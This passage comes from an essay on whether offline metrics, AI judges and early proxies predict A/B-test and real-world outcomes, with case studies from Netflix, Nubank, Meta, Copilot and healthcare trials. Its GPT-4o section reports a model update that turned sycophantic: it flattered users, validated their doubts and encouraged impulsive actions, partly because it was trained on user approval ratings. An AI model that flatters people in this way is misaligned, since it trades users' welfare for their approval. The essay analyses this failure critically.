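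Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten groups by which headline feature was added or removed. R² reached 0.15 in one group, but no group had more than 27 changes, and chance could explain the relationship in every group.

### Early results at Netflix

Netflix has tested an easier kind of proxy on a similar number of experiments. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether two weeks of data from an A/B test could replace two months. They took 200 past tests of recommendation algorithms, with 1,098 altered versions in total, and fitted a regression that predicts a member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14. The prediction is called a surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the average index among members with the new version minus the average among the others.

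Decisions from the index matched those from the full 63 days about 95 percent of the time. But an analyst who always answered "no clear effect" would have been right 79 percent of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not statistically significant. The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that showed a significant benefit on the index, 79 percent also showed one at two months. The index detected 65 percent of the changes that had a significant benefit at two months, and none of the changes it showed as beneficial turned out to be significantly harmful.

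Zhang and colleagues calculate that with two-week tests, Netflix would need about 53 percent more experiments to find the same number of improvements. Shorter tests could allow up to four times as many experiments, so they look worthwhile.

A surrogate index can combine many early measures, but it depends on conditions set out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026). Regressing the outcome on early measures alone can mislead if something else affects both, so the general form of the index also uses what the company knew about each person beforehand. The product change must also affect the outcome only through the early measures, and the relationship between those measures and the outcome in old data must hold in the new experiment.

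Netflix's index met these conditions more easily than most scores would because it was an early measurement of the same outcome on the same people. A judge's marks on stock questions don't have that advantage. The two Netflix measurements also overlap, since the first 14 days are part of the 63. A chance rise in those 14 days raises both, so they agree more than they would if the company had measured them on separate groups.

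*Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports practitioners' warnings that early readings can also be unreliable when the outcome is rare, such as a travel booking, or when a product is new or radically changed. Early revenue can also mislead where a company can raise it at the expense of users' engagement.

Netflix has since used its records to choose a proxy as well as to check one. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used 123 past tests to compare how much the company would have gained in total under different launch rules. A new proxy metric did better than the existing one, and Netflix adopted it.

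### Customer support at Nubank

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, has the real product closest to Schultzberg's invented one. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's agent for answering questions about the delivery of bank cards. AI judges checked the agent's conversations for five kinds of failure, and A/B tests measured customer satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not.

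Across ten versions of the agent, lower failure rates went with higher satisfaction. The two best versions cut failures by about 20 to 25 percentage points from the baseline and raised satisfaction by 37. Another version barely changed either measure. The share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points, so it is unlikely that the agent raised satisfaction merely by passing difficult customers to staff, which Gupta and colleagues mention as an easy way to do so.

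This is trial-level evidence that improving a score went with improving the outcome, but it comes mostly from large changes. The baseline agent could only look up information and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could track a card and send a replacement, which would help on almost any sensible measure. Because each version built on earlier ones, the ten results are not independent. Gupta and colleagues also used the scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them, so the records don't show whether customers would have liked any of them. A team at Nubank deciding whether to launch a new wording that cuts failures by 2 points can't learn much from this about whether it will improve the outcome.

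Nubank later added simulated customers to its testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the judges' marks on simulated and real conversations. The comparison covered only four versions of the agent, so the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.8 to 0.99. It also didn't include customers' outcomes.

The simulations were still useful for finding candidates. The researchers tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose an open model to replace GPT-5.2 in a card-management agent. In its first simulations, the open model failed to retrieve a card's status 35 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.2. The team reduced these failures by rewriting the model's instructions. In the live test that followed, the replacement raised the share of customers who needed no human by 8.8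 points, with no significant change in satisfaction. A rule rejecting any model that scored worse on one measure would have excluded it. Nubank still relies on A/B tests to decide which changes to keep.

### A larger test at Meta

Researchers at Meta came closer to the design Schultzberg recommends. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how changes to a conversational assistant would affect users' engagement over seven days. They had each version answer the same 4,832 prompts, taken from past conversations. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to bring the user back within six hours, and a formula fitted to earlier A/B tests converted the average estimate into a predicted effect on engagement.

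The most important part of the study is that the formula was frozen before the eight A/B tests used to judge it. Those tests supplied 113 comparisons between a new version and its control.

| On the 113 later comparisons | Classifier score alone | Score converted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Predictions in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |

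The classifier's raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, even though the classifier had learned to predict whether users return, which sounds like the right target. Past experiments on the product provided the information needed to correct the score. A team with only the classifier could not have known that the score was wrong.

The 113 comparisons provide less evidence than 113 separate trials would, because comparisons from one experiment can share users and versions. The predictions were also better when the two versions used models of different capability than when the models were equally capable, so part of the success came from easier comparisons. Li and colleagues recommend using the method to decide which versions to test first, but still relying on randomised experiments as the evidence for launch.

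*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) also reports that benchmarks did not perfectly predict results with users. The developers combine benchmarks with hands-on testing and A/B tests because each reveals different aspects of the product. Without any change to the model, hiding suggestions that a programmer had already ignored reduced the number of dismissed suggestions per user by 22 percent. A benchmark of the model alone could not have predicted this reduction.

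Users also adapt to a new model by writing different prompts. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that, because of this, comparing models on fixed prompts isn't enough to predict the result of an A/B test, unless the company has some reason to think the change in prompts won't alter the models' ranking.

### An update that users liked

The A/B test has served as the target outcome so far, but it measures clicks, ratings or return visits over days or weeks, and a company may care about something else. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in A/B tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

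The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it gave users pleasing responses even when these were bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, decided by the 27th that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

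Before the launch, OpenAI's tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against the testers' doubts and decided to launch the model.

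OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the sycophancy. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It did not report an experiment that separated the causes.

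OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures in its A/B tests. It therefore judged the model partly by the kind of approval it had trained it on, so the A/B test was not a fully held-out evaluation. Randomisation let OpenAI attribute any rise in users' ratings to the update, but it couldn't ensure that higher ratings were good for users.

Even a perfect version of Schultzberg's rule would not have prevented this launch if the rule's outcome had been short-term approval. A high trial-level R² would only have let OpenAI ship the update sooner. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy to its launch tests and said it would block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. Long-term satisfaction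 is still a surrogate if the aim is people's welfare, but flattery seems less likely to raise satisfaction for months than for a week.

### What a healthcare benchmark can't measure

Medicine has clearer outcomes than a chatbot company, and in some trials researchers can compare a model's answers with what patients decide. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) uses one such trial to separate the faults that a better benchmark could fix from those it could not.

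In the trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, language models identified the right medical condition 95 percent of the time when given a complete description written by a doctor. Members of the public who discussed the same cases with a model identified the right condition only 34 percent of the time, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues broke down the 61-point difference by making the test more realistic one step at a time.

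| Conditions of the test | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor writes one complete description | 95% | – |
| Member of the public writes one description | 83% | 12 points |
| Member of the public has a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
| Person, not the model, gives the final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first 31 points come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which concern the conversations themselves. A benchmark's makers can collect real conversations and rewrite the test to match them. The other 30 depend on outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that a patient who receives a correct answer will accept it. A benchmark can't test these, however realistic its conversations, because it ends when the model answers.

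The exact split comes from one trial, and taking the steps in a different order could change how much of the 31 points is attributed to each of the two task assumptions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions fall between their two categories, and they offer the numbers as an illustration.

As with the code that maintainers rejected, the gap alone doesn't show whether improving the model would help. If people gave the right answer in a fixed proportion of the cases the model got right, here 34/64 or about 53 percent, raising the model's accuracy in conversation by 10 points would raise theirs by about 5. But a more accurate model might give longer answers that fewer people follow, which would lower the proportion. Finding out would require a study that records people's decisions with both versions of the model.

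Raman and colleagues also describe a trial, led by Jason Abaluck, of language models as assistants to health workers. The workers rethought their diagnoses and rated the notes written with the model's help more favourably, but they got no better at testing the patients who needed it. Better wording in the notes might well have raised the ratings further, but the researchers would still have had to record who was tested and who was ill to find out whether it helped patients.
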